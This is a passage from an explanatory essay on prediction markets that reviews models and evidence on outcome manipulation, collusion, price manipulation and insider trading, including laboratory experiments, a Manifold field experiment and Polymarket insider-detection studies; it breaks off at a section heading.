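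In the last situation, the deciders' purchases have pushed the price of their 40 contracts to 100% by the time the forecasts are scored. The market is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is slightly better than in the market without deciders, because 40 uncertain events have become certain. As with the product head who delayed the phone, the score improves even though the deciders changed the outcomes.

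The return to calibration depends on whether traders can estimate how often deciders act. They might be able to estimate this from a long series of similar contracts, but they would have little evidence for a new kind of question or when a single official has unusual control.

### When her own trades reveal the plan

A decider, like Kyle's insider, profits most if nobody recognizes her orders. If other traders recognize them, the rising price gives her a reason to abandon the plan.

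Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens, and the event won't happen unless she spends $300 to cause it. If she acts, she is left with $700. If other traders suspect her plan and bid the price up to 90 cents, she can sell for $900 and do nothing, so 90 cents is too high. At 50 cents, she does better by acting, so 50 cents is too low. Only a price of 70 cents is consistent with her behavior, because she then gains equally from acting and selling, and that price is calibrated if she acts 70% of the time. In general, the price is 1 − c/q, where c is her cost of causing the event and q is the number of contracts she holds, so it would depend on her costs and the size of her bet.

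This case is extreme because it assumes that she can sell all her contracts at 70 cents without anyone noticing. But it shows that a decider can profit from suspicion alone, by buying contracts, letting others conclude that she is about to act, and selling to them.

Her trades may also warn people who can stop her. If the price of a contract on a factory fire jumps and the owner hires guards who prevent the fire, the high price will look like a bad forecast afterward, even though it helped prevent the fire. Anonymous trading makes such warnings harder to use, because the owner can see that someone expects a fire but doesn't know whom to watch.

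### Employees who bet on their own project

In these examples only one person can influence each event, but in a company many people can. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, offered what they believed was the first formal analysis of the problem. In their model, employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. They start with different opinions, receive private information and dislike risk. Each can help the project or hold it back, at a personal cost that rises faster and faster with the effort, and all of them know that their colleagues can do the same. Their efforts add up on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

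log-odds of success = opinion + everyone's private information + everyone's effort

A trader's opinion is the log-odds they start with, and sabotage counts as negative effort. Employees push for whichever outcome they have bet on, success or failure. Some of their effort cancels out and is wasted, but some net influence usually remains.

When two traders are equally cautious, the price determines whether that influence raises or lowers the project's chance of success. Each trader's effort grows with the gap between her belief and the price. Suppose the price is 30%, an optimist believes the chance of success is 50%, and a pessimist believes it is about 16%. The optimist's gap is 20 percentage points and the pessimist's is about 14, so the optimist makes the greater effort and the project becomes more likely to succeed. At prices above 50%, the pessimist has the larger gap and the project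 becomes less likely to succeed.

The betting therefore moves the project's chance of success toward 50%, but never past it. In this model, a manager who opens a market on a project that is likely to succeed raises its chance of failure. The manager also learns from the price, but Ottaviani and Sørensen leave open whether that information is worth the interference.

The price can still serve as a probability that accounts for all the private information and manipulation, but this depends on the special assumption that a trader's willingness to risk a given sum doesn't change with her wealth. Otherwise, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased. They also assume that traders ignore how their own trades affect the price, an assumption they admit may be unrealistic.

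The partial cancellation requires traders on both sides of the bet who can influence the event. If the product head from the earlier phone example bets on a delay, outsiders can take the other side of her bet but can't make the phone ship on time.

Employees also have salaries and reputations to protect. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two colleagues who choose each week between high and low effort on a joint project. They are also paid for forecasting its success, under a quadratic rule based on the Brier score. If high effort brings a net reward or a net cost outside the market, and the amount lies within a certain range, they work as hard as they would have without a market and forecast honestly. If effort makes no difference to them outside the market, they may shirk and misreport.

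This fits the profit formula, because an employee whose job already rewards success faces a higher cost c of sabotage. But the employer in the model has the advantage of seeing and rewarding each week's effort immediately, while in many real jobs a manager could not tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Each colleague in the model also assumes that the other looks no further ahead than the current forecast.

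### What it costs never to reward harm

A sponsor could instead try to design the payments so that nobody ever gains by causing harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such mechanisms "principal-aligned", the principal being the person who pays for the forecast. They identify all the scoring rules that reward honest forecasts and are principal-aligned. They also prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case cost n times as much as an ordinary one, up to a constant factor.

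A simple bonus shows how the cost can grow. If a harmful event has a 5% chance and forecasts are paid by a logarithmic scoring rule with b = $1,000, someone who can cause the event earns up to $2,996 by forecasting it and then causing it. She earns only $51 if she forecasts that it won't happen and leaves it alone. The sponsor can remove the difference by promising her about $2,945 if no harm occurs. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still has a reason to forecast honestly.

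But the sponsor may not know which forecasters could cause the harm, and must then promise the bonus to all of them. With 100 forecasters, that comes to about $294,000, whereas the ordinary scoring rule would have paid them at most $3,000 in total. On a public exchange, the cost would have no limit, because people could open accounts just to collect the bonus.

Shi and colleagues found a similar overpayment when they allowed for uncertainty about what the sponsor wants and for limits on what forecasters can do. Their result is a strong argument against relying on payments alone when the crowd is large. The argument is weaker when the sponsor knows that only three people could cause the harm, because he can pay those three or keep them out of the market.

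### When the voters are also the traders

Some events depend entirely on the choices of a few people. Chakraborty and Das modeled such cases in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) and developed the model further in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016). The model applies, for example, to a market in which students bet on the ratings they will give a course instructor.

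The model has two students, Alice and Bob, who each have a private impression of the instructor, good or bad. Alice trades first, under a market scoring rule that opens at 50%. Bob then trades with a known probability. Finally, both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average vote, which is nothing, 50 cents or a dollar. Alice votes whichever way pays her most. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise votes honestly.

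If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does best by predicting the vote. She sets the price to the average vote she expects, so the price is a real forecast. If the students' impressions tend to agree or tend to disagree, others can also work out Alice's impression from the price.

If Bob is more likely to trade, Alice invites him to collude. Under the logarithmic rule, she moves the price to 80% and stops. Bob then moves it to 100%, and both vote 1 whatever they think of the instructor. With b = $1,000, Alice earns $470 and Bob earns $223. They can do the same in the other direction, with Alice stopping at 20%.

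Alice stops at 80% because a higher price would make it more profitable for Bob to vote against her. If she moved the price to 90%, Bob would earn $105 by raising it to 100% and voting with her. He would earn $511 by voting against her and returning the price to 50%, which would then match the average vote. At 80% the two choices pay him the same. The students need no private agreement, because Bob can see from the price which vote Alice is offering to coordinate on.

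Even a small chance that Bob will trade can make collusion worthwhile. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples for the logarithmic rule, Alice is almost undecided about whether Bob's impression is good or bad, and collusion is worthwhile once he has more than a 17% chance of trading. In another, she is 82% sure that his impression is bad, and a chance of just over 4% is enough.

When the two students collude, the final price predicts the rating perfectly, but the rating no longer depends on what either of them thinks of the instructor. If Bob doesn't appear, the price stays at 20% or 80%, which is not a good forecast of the vote. A university that wanted to know which instructors were good would learn more from the ratings it had before it opened the market.

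Two students who share the whole decision are close to a worst case. Chakraborty and Das expect the temptation to manipulate the outcome to be weak where each person has little influence, as in a large election. They sketch a version of the model with additional voters who don't trade. It produces the same two kinds of outcome, but the trades reveal some private information even when the traders collude. They compare their model with Augur, a betting platform where the people who report results can bet on the same contracts. Voting for a result there to win a bet would be settlement manipulation.

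### Profiting from a secret choice

A decider can also make money by creating doubt about what she will do. Suppose a minister has to approve or reject a bridge. Ordinarily she would explain her thinking as she went along, and by the final week a contract on approval would trade at 95 cents. If she then bought Yes and approved the bridge, she would make only 5 cents per contract. But if she hides her thinking, the price may still be 50 cents, and she can make 50 cents per contract on whichever side she chooses. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $1,000, this raises the most she can make by buying Yes and approving the bridge from $51 to $693.

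An insider who learns a secret through her job has a reason to delay its publication. A trader who decides the outcome can also create the secret, by postponing the decision, hinting in both directions or even tossing a coin. If she tosses a coin, a price of 50% is perfectly calibrated, and her trades after the toss improve the Brier score from 0.25 toward zero. By that measure she appears to be the most valuable informant in the market, but the public would not have needed her information if she had been open from the start. Her profits encourage her to create more uncertainty, just as paying a kidnapper for a hostage's location encourages more kidnapping.

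The minister's profit depends on people willing to bet against her. A market maker who realizes that she is trading will widen his spread or stop quoting prices, as happens in Glosten and Milgrom's model when there are too many insiders. She can profit most from a popular question where her trades are a small share of the total and other traders don't expect them.

It would also be hard to prove what she had done. Ministers often have good reasons to keep a decision confidential or change their minds, and a trader who sees the price stuck at 50 cents can't tell whether the minister is undecided or waiting to buy.

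## Experiments with insiders and price manipulators

In Kyle's model, the insider calculates exactly how much to trade, and in Glosten and Milgrom's, the market maker knows how common insiders are. Real traders may be less careful. Economists can test how real people trade in laboratory markets, where the experimenter decides what a security will pay and who knows it. The experimenter can measure how far the price was from the correct one, whereas nobody learns the true probability of a single election result.

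### When some traders know the payoff

Plott and Sunder published an early test in 1982, in *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information*. Participants traded a security whose payoff depended on a random draw. Some knew the result before trading opened, and the others didn't know who these insiders were. After participants repeated the market under the same conditions, the price moved almost immediately to roughly what the security would have been worth if everyone had known the result. The insiders made practically the same profits as everyone else.

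The information reached the price much faster than in Kyle's model, and the uninformed traders lost very little money. Competition is a likely reason, because an insider who held back would have left the profit to the others, while Kyle's model has only one insider. The result is therefore more reassuring when 40 employees have read a memo than when only one official knows of a decision. The laboratory insiders also got their information free and could not lose their jobs for using it. An employee who could be fired would have little reason to take that risk if they expected to earn no more than an ordinary bettor.

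### When each trader knows part of the answer

Many insiders know only part of the answer, like the member of the Federal Reserve's committee who knows her own vote. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) studied whether a price can combine such fragments. In one version of the experiment, as described in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020), a security paid 50, 240 or 490 "francs", which participants later exchanged for dollars. The experimenters ruled out one of the two wrong amounts for half of the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest. No trader knew the right amount, but the two halves could have worked it out together.

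Suppose the three amounts are equally likely and the security will pay 50. Traders who know that it won't pay 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know that it won't pay 490 value it at 145. If they all rely only on their own information, the price will be about 270 for something worth 50. But a careful trader might notice that nobody is bidding more than 270. Anyone who knew that the security wouldn't pay 50 would value it at 365 and bid higher, so the careful trader can infer that it will pay 50.

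Plott and Sunder ran 11 sessions. Prices reflected the traders' combined information when the security paid every holder the same amount or when each possible result of the draw had its own contract, but not when a single security paid different amounts to different holders.

Economists have often cited this work as proof that markets pool scattered information. Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful versions with 144 students in 20 sessions of 12 traders, collecting four times as much data as the original, and could not reproduce the result. By average error, prices were closer to what traders would pay if they ignored one another than to what they would pay if they combined their information. The researchers calculated that someone who began with even odds that combined information predicts prices better should have been about 95% confident after the original experiment, but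 only 0.2% confident after the repetition. The calculation assumes that the effect, if real, is as large as the original data implied.

Eight new sessions with 96 participants combined the two helpful features, as real prediction markets do. Each possible result had its own contract, which paid every holder the same. In every session, the price was closer to the fully informed value than to the value traders would reach on their own information. Over the last rounds of each session, it was on average 48 francs from the first value and 127 from the second.

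The participants needed practice, though. In one set of sessions, the winning contract in the first round paid 525 francs but traded at an average of 230. When the same contract won again in the twelfth round, the average was 510. Traders in a monthly inflation contract get similar practice, unlike traders in a contract on whether a particular minister will resign. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) call this pooling of information "fragile" in the published version of the study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* They had earlier urged others to repeat their successful experiment before relying on it, which is sensible given what happened to the experiment before it.

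### Letting traders choose whether to face insiders

Insiders can improve a price only if other people stay to trade with them. Merl, Palan and colleagues tested this in *Insider trading regulation and trader migration* by running two laboratory markets side by side with different rules on insider trading. Informed traders preferred the unregulated market, and as a result uninformed traders were more active there too.

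This weakens Bainbridge's objection that nobody would bet against a person who can't lose. It doesn't show that the uninformed traders chose wisely, because people may go to the busiest market even if they lose money there. The experiment also suggests that an exchange that bans insiders while a competitor admits them could lose ordinary customers along with the insiders, though real customers have loyalties and legal restrictions that laboratory traders don't.

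A ban may also help people other than those it is meant to protect. Hauser and Schredelseker (2018) simulated a financial market in *Who benefits from insider regulation?* and found that very well-informed traders gained the most when insiders were excluded. That fits Fishman and Hagerty's argument that insiders compete with researchers. The analyst who counts shipments of phone parts would benefit from a ban on the employee with the memo, but the casual bettor would then lose money to the analyst instead of the employee.

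### Paying traders to push the price

Price manipulators, unlike insiders, want the price to be wrong. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter studied them in a laboratory experiment published in 2006, which *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, summarizes. Participants received different information about what a security was worth. In some markets, half of them also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they wanted a high price whatever their information. Everyone knew there were manipulators, but not who they were.

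The manipulators tried to raise the price, but the other traders allowed for this and accepted lower prices. The manipulators had no effect on accuracy.

That is good evidence that traders can resist a large group of manipulators, but prices in the experiment were not very accurate even without manipulation. Corgnet and colleagues list it among several studies that adapted Plott and Sunder's design with a single security and found substantial mispricing. The manipulators failed to make a poor forecast worse, but they might still have damaged a good one.

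A manipulator's effect on the forecast depends largely on what the other traders know. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, imagine a contract on how often other researchers will cite a scientific paper. The paper's author is up for tenure and will spend any amount to make the forecast look high. In their model, she has no information of her own and trades before one honest trader. If he knows what she is doing, her trade has no effect because he ignores it. If he suspects nothing, she can pretend to have the most favorable information possible, and he believes her. If he is unsure, she sometimes chooses a slightly less extreme price to be more convincing.

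Traders lose nothing by ignoring a manipulator who has no useful information. A manipulator who is also an insider is a harder problem, because traders who ignore her lose what she knows. Chen and colleagues analyze such a case. A public health agency runs a market on the coming flu season and will buy more vaccine if the forecast is high. A vaccine maker has private data about the flu but wants a high price whatever the data show.

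Suppose a company's data put the chance of a severe flu season at either 30% or 60%, and convincing everyone of the higher figure is worth $400 in extra sales. The company trades once, under the logarithmic scoring rule with b = $1,000. If its data indicate 30%, moving the price to 60% costs it $184 on average compared with trading honestly. Lying is profitable, so the other traders can't trust a price of 60%. Moving the price to 80% would cost $583, which is more than the lie is worth. But if the data indicate 60%, moving the price to 80% costs only $105. The company can therefore show that its data indicate 60% by moving the price to 80%. Traders who understand its incentives then correct the price to 60%.

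This requires everyone to know about the company's interest in the price. If the other traders only suspect it, they cannot distinguish a vaccine maker that is lying from a laboratory that has the same data and no vaccine to sell, and that would move the price to 60%. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders are unsure whether an outside incentive exists, and it would be large, no equilibrium has a price that reveals all the information. Mistrust can therefore make a forecast worse even if the suspected trader is honest. Chen and colleagues also found equilibria in which everyone knows about the incentive and the price also fails to reveal all the information, because the company may make the same trades whatever its data show.

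In the 2006 experiment, the manipulators were anonymous and could not have earned trust in this way, yet accuracy did not suffer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the result may differ from their model's because of that anonymity and because the bonus depended on prices throughout trading instead of the final price. The spread of information probably mattered too. In Plott and Sunder's design, half of the traders hold each clue, so honest traders can supply what a manipulator conceals. They could not do so for the vaccine maker's data, which nobody else has.

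### How a manipulator can pay for research

Under some conditions, a manipulator can make the price more accurate. Hanson and Oprea make this argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), using a market like Kyle's. A manipulator who trades for reasons unrelated to the outcome loses money on average to better-informed traders. The larger those losses, the more other people can earn by becoming informed.

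Suppose the best available research would put the chance of the phone arriving on time at 40%, but a shareholder who wants good headlines will pay up to 60 cents for Yes. Anyone who has done the research can sell to her at 60 cents and gain an average of 20 cents per contract. If she buys 5,000 contracts at that price, she loses an average of $1,000. An analyst who would not otherwise have spent $500 counting shipments could recover that cost by selling to her.

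Extra random trading makes the price more informative in Hanson and Oprea's model, but not in Kyle's, because Hanson and Oprea let people decide how much to find out. Huang and Shoham report that the manipulator's average target price has no effect in Hanson and Oprea's model, since the other traders expect it and adjust. But the less predictable her target is, the more accurate the price becomes on average.

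The model assumes traders know both the manipulator's average target and how much it varies. They are unlikely to know either about a stranger who is buying for the first time. The result also concerns average accuracy, so a false price can still mislead someone who reads it an hour before the informed traders arrive. A manipulator who needs only one day's headlines may accept her losses to get them.

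### Random bets on real markets

People have long tried to manipulate real betting markets. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf documented attempts in American political markets from the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to make their chances look better. In 1999 a party in the Berlin state election emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts. According to Chen and colleagues, the price rose only temporarily.

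Historical cases like these can't show how well manipulation works, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Placing bets at random avoids this problem. The economist Colin Camerer did this at racetracks in a study published in 1998, placing large bets on particular horses and canceling them about 12 minutes later. The effect of the bets disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election and also found no lasting effect. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition.

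Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested that conclusion on a much larger scale. They used Manifold, a site where people bet with Mana, a currency they could convert into charitable donations at 100 Mana to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. They bought enough Yes to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough No to lower it by five in another, and left the remaining markets alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

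| Time after the bets | Gap between the Yes and No groups, in percentage points | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 56% |

More than half of the distortion remained 60 days later. The 60-day figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so the exact share is uncertain, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the remaining distortion.

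The markets were small, averaging 27 traders when the bets were placed. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, so a manipulator could have shifted any of these forecasts by five points for $2 or less. On most of these questions, few people would have had enough at stake to correct the price.

Busier markets recovered faster. In markets with above-median trading the previous day, prices reversed about half of the change within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. Prices reversed 33% of the change in markets with more traders and 17% in those with fewer. They also reversed 47% when the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 23% when it did not, although this difference was only marginally significant. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so they can't be sure that any of the features caused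 the faster recovery.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible to dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered partway, but still differed between the two groups on every day recorded. In markets with some trading in the day before the bet, prices recovered by about 43%, similar to the figure for Mana. Real money did not remove the distortion, though Manifold closed these markets before anyone could follow them for two months.

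The racetrack result need not conflict with this, because races are frequent and finish soon, and regular bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Fifteen bets on one election were also too few to reveal a modest long-term effect. The older conclusion that the effects of manipulation soon disappear probably holds where many people are ready to trade against it, but it was too strong for quiet markets.

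The lasting distortion was small. After 60 days, the average market was about 2.8 percentage points from where it would have been without the manipulation. If the original price was the correct probability, an error of that size raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0008. It would matter mainly to someone who acts when the price crosses a threshold, such as an agency that orders vaccine at 50%.

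Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a determined manipulator would do better with repeated bets of varying sizes than with a single bet. They suspect that very large price moves would be less persuasive, since other traders would find the new price implausible.

### Why a wrong price can persist

Other traders may fail to correct a price because they lack the money or because they believe the price is right. Rasooly and Rozzi's model includes both reasons. In the basic version, 11 traders have $100 each, and their probability estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider buys enough Yes to raise the price from 50% to 55%. The traders sell Yes or buy No in response, but they are cautious and have limited funds, so they reverse only about 40% of the increase. With more traders, more of the increase is reversed.

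The model then lets traders take the price as evidence, so each trader's new estimate is a weighted average of the price and her own opinion. If traders give all the weight to the price, they see no error to correct and the whole distortion remains. This is awkward for prediction markets, because their defenders recommend that newspaper readers learn from the price in the same way. Learning from the price helps when an insider moved it but hurts when a manipulator did. An independent forecast helps traders tell the difference, which could be why prices recovered faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus.

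*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one group has far more money than anyone else and a biased view of the result. The group moves the price further when it holds a larger share of the market's capital. The distortion lasts longer when other traders follow the price or are slow to change their minds.

A market's total size offers limited protection against manipulation if one trader supplies much of the money. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a price change of a given size might last longer in a very valuable market, because correcting it would cost more and a large bet would look better informed. They have not tested this, and prices recovered fastest in the busiest markets they studied.

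### Outcomes that no trader could change

The traders in these experiments could know something about the outcome or push the price, but they could not decide what happened. In the laboratory experiments, a random draw fixed the payoff. Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets on outside events, such as wars and elections, which a few dollars' worth of bets could hardly affect.

The Berlin party manipulated its own market price to try to change the election result, hoping that a higher price would influence voters. Its price rose temporarily, but this doesn't show whether any votes changed. A party could gain from a false price even if it lasted only until polling day.

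An experimenter could let a trader control the payoff directly. Suppose one of the 12 people in Plott and Sunder's market could secretly pay 100 francs to raise a security's payoff from 50 to 490. She could buy the security cheaply and then raise the payoff. Price error would not reveal the harm, because the price could rise to match the new payoff. To detect it, the experimenter would have to run the same draws with and without such a trader and compare how often the security paid 490.

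## Trading data: how common informed trading is and whether it improves prices

Researchers studying a real exchange have to infer who the insiders are from the trades, whereas an experimenter running a laboratory market knows because she gave them their information. Polymarket provides the most data for this because it records trades on a public blockchain, a permanent ledger that anyone can read.

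### What the ledger shows and hides

The ledger lists the contract, price, size and time of every wallet's trades. A wallet is an account identified by a code instead of a name. Researchers can calculate a wallet's profit, see when its owner first used it and often trace where its money came from.

Trading data doesn't show who owns a wallet, how the owner got her information or whether she broke a duty by using it, as Macey and Enriques point out. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) tried to trace the money behind suspicious bets. According to its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the trail often ends at a company that holds funds for thousands of customers, and only someone with subpoena power can find out which customer placed the bet. One person can also use several wallets, so an insider who divides her bet among ten of them looks like ten smaller bettors.

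Some of the recorded trades aren't real bets. Macey and Enriques cite an estimate by Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi (2025) that about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume was wash trading. Wash traders in effect trade with themselves, for example to earn rewards for being active.

Kalshi's public data, unlike Polymarket's, doesn't let outsiders follow an account from one contract to another, but it does show whether the taker in each trade bought Yes or No. It also includes past bid and ask prices, which Polymarket's public record lacks. Researchers have therefore used Polymarket to study individual traders and Kalshi to study what informed trading costs market makers.

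### Separating skill from luck

*Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026) examines Polymarket's records from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 contracts and $13.76 billion in trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the April version of this work in detail.

A list of the most profitable accounts would mix good forecasters with lucky gamblers. To separate them, Gómez-Cram and colleagues replayed each account's history 10,000 times. They kept the contract, size, price and time of every trade, but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They reversed an account's trades on the same event either all together or not at all, since someone who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" has made one bet. An account counted as skilled if its actual profit was higher than its profit in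 more than 95% of the replays.

A trader who makes equal bets at 50 cents on ten unrelated events counts as skilled if she wins nine, because only about 1% of random replays do as well. If she wins seven, she still makes money but counts as lucky, because about 17% of replays do as well.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of gains or losses |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | With market makers, more than 30% of gains |
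| Market makers | 0.1% | Included above |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | About 69% of gains |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | With unskilled losers, all losses |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | Included above |

Orders from the skilled accounts predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. Skill also seemed to last. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts using one set of events and tested them on events they had held back. Of the accounts that were skilled on the first set, 44% were also skilled on the second, compared with about 10% of skilled mutual fund managers in earlier research.

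Macey and Enriques, who describe the June version, take this as evidence that neither the crowd nor insiders make prediction markets accurate. The skilled accounts traded an average of 78 contracts each, across many subjects. Their owners reacted quickly to news, bet against common biases and traded on inconsistencies between related prices. An employee with inside information usually knows about only one organization, so this breadth suggests that most of the skilled accounts belonged to analysts. The crowd supplied about 70% of the volume but almost none of the information, which is close to what Grossman and Stiglitz's theory requires.

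The replay test can also count a trader as skilled when she simply has a habit of buying favorites. Suppose she buys the same number of contracts at 95 cents on ten unrelated events, and each event really has a 95% chance. She makes nothing on average, but she has a 60% chance of winning all ten bets. If she does, only one random replay in 1,024 does as well, because every reversed trade loses money. She would then count as skilled, and if she kept buying favorites, she would have a 60% chance of passing again on ten new events. If the test works as Nechepurenko describes it, some of the 3% could be traders like her, and they could account for some of the group's persistence. The finding about price changes is harder to explain this way, because the price of a fairly priced favorite should not rise on average.

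Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) are less sure that skill lasts. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they found that Polymarket traders' monthly performance was only modestly persistent, and they warn that even this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. Like Gómez-Cram and colleagues, they judge that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

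Nechepurenko objects that the skilled group mixes very different people. Sports and politics each account for about 36% of Polymarket's volume, and cryptocurrency accounts for about 19%. Someone who reads basketball injury reports quickly and someone who repeatedly sees classified plans could both pass the test. He argues that regulators would need separate results for each subject before they could use the test.

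The same difficulty affects comparisons between markets and professional forecasters. Gómez-Cram wrote in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of earnings outcomes the day before the announcement, compared with 62% for analysts. By then, some employees know the result. The markets may have done better because their traders analyzed public data well, because employees traded, or both.

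### Counting likely insiders

The skill test needs repeated bets, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues' main analysis required an account to have traded on at least ten events. An insider who opens an account, bets on one secret and leaves can't pass it. In the April version, the researchers therefore used a separate test for insiders. They flagged an account if its owner:

- opened it within seven days before an event and stopped trading once the event was settled;
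- traded only on that event, with at least $1,000 in volume and at least $1,000 in profit.

They found 1,950 such accounts. The average profit was about $15,000 and the median was $2,758.

Many innocent traders would meet these conditions. Nechepurenko lists newcomers drawn in by a famous event, programs built for a single event, and traders who open a new wallet each time for privacy. Luck alone could also produce many false positives. Suppose 10,000 people open accounts the week before an election, each spend $1,000 on one side of a 50-cent contract, and never return. If half win, they make $1,000 each. The test flags all 5,000 winners and none of the losers, although nobody had inside information.

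The test also misses insiders who use an old account, bet on a second event or keep their profit below $1,000. Nechepurenko notes that nobody has reported how many of the flagged accounts belong to insiders, so the number of accounts wrongly flagged can't be compared with the number of insiders missed.

By June, according to Macey and Enriques, the researchers had changed their criteria to implausibly good records in the kinds of markets where insiders are likely, suspicious timing, and buyers who seemed not to care about the price. These criteria identified 967 accounts, which made up about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits, and were active in 6% of markets. The number of suspects had halved between two versions of the same study, which shows how much the count depends on the definition.

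Macey and Enriques conclude that insider trading is "localized and sporadic". The figures for volume and profit support this conclusion, but the share of Polymarket contracts with suspected insiders, 6%, supports it less well. They call insider trading commonplace in the stock market, citing an estimate by Patel and Putniņš that it occurs in one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements. By that standard, 6% is not rare. The stock market estimate is also meant to include trading that nobody prosecuted, while the Polymarket figure covers only accounts that looked suspicious.

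The 6% is a share of all contracts, including many on which hardly anyone could have inside information. Cryptocurrency accounted for 37% of the contracts in the April data. If none of the suspected insiders traded on cryptocurrency, they were active in nearly 10% of the remaining contracts. Adding thousands of short-term bets on the price of Bitcoin would lower the overall percentage even if the amount of insider trading stayed the same. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) shows that the number of new cryptocurrency contracts grew about a hundredfold in 2025.

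Macey and Enriques also argue that most insiders in prediction markets learn only one secret they can trade on, unlike company managers, who see new results every quarter. That is plausible for someone who knows how a television series ends. But if the 6% refers to the same 210,322 contracts, the 967 accounts were active in about 12,600 of them, or at least 13 each on average. Some of these would be near-duplicates, such as the same question with different deadlines, but 13 is still a high average for people with a single secret.

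The risk appears to be concentrated in contracts on decisions made by few people. ACDC analyzed all of Polymarket's settled contracts and found disproportionately strong signs of insider trading in political questions decided by small groups. The signs were clearest in contracts on military action. A low exchange-wide average therefore offers little reassurance to someone reading the price of one of these contracts.

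### Why a 70% success rate proves little

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*. They screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a contract separately, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. Five things raised the score:

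- a large bet compared with other people's bets;
- a large bet compared with the same wallet's other bets;
- a high profit;
- a purchase shortly before the event;
- trades that were nearly all on one side.

The screen picked out 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which made about $143 million. In a summary published in March 2026, Mitts and Ofir reported that these bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance. They called the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" on anomalous profit, because the screen left out sales, positions under $500 and traders who deliberately kept their bets small.

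A success rate is informative only when compared with the prices the traders paid. Someone who buys 100 unrelated contracts at 74 cents should win about 74 of them and make no money. The suspicious traders had mostly bought favorites. Macey and Enriques give this comparison from the August version, which covers the 197,705 pairs whose contracts had been settled. The prices these traders paid implied that 74.35% of the pairs would end on the winning side, and 75.03% did, a difference of about 1,350 pairs. The 69.9% figure is lower because it counts only pairs that made a profit, and a trader can lose money on earlier sales and still end up on the winning side.

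Counting winning bets leaves out how much money was on each. In total, the pairs earned about $119 million more than their prices implied. Those in the two highest score bands earned $171.8 million more, while those in the two lowest earned $52.8 million less. If some of these traders had inside information, they are most likely in the top bands.

But profit is one of the five things that raise the score, so the top bands would contain an unusual number of winners even if every trader had guessed. The screen selects for large bets that succeeded, whether because of inside information, careful research or luck. A fairer test would score bets only on what was visible before the outcome, such as their size and timing, and then check whether the high-scoring bets won more often than their prices implied.

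The August version is more cautious than the March summary. Macey and Enriques report that Mitts and Ofir now describe the flagged pairs as candidates for investigation and no longer present the $143 million as a lower bound on insider profits. This change is sensible because the total may leave out some insiders' profits and include those of lucky or skillful traders, and nobody knows which error is larger.

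Even a perfect measure of traders' advantage would not show that anyone had broken a rule. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts mentions traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election. He counts their results as nonpublic information because the rest of the world didn't have them. These traders had created their own advantage. A campaign worker who used a confidential poll to place bets might leave the same pattern of trades, and an investigator would need her name and employment contract to tell the difference.

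### Why market makers keep trading with insiders

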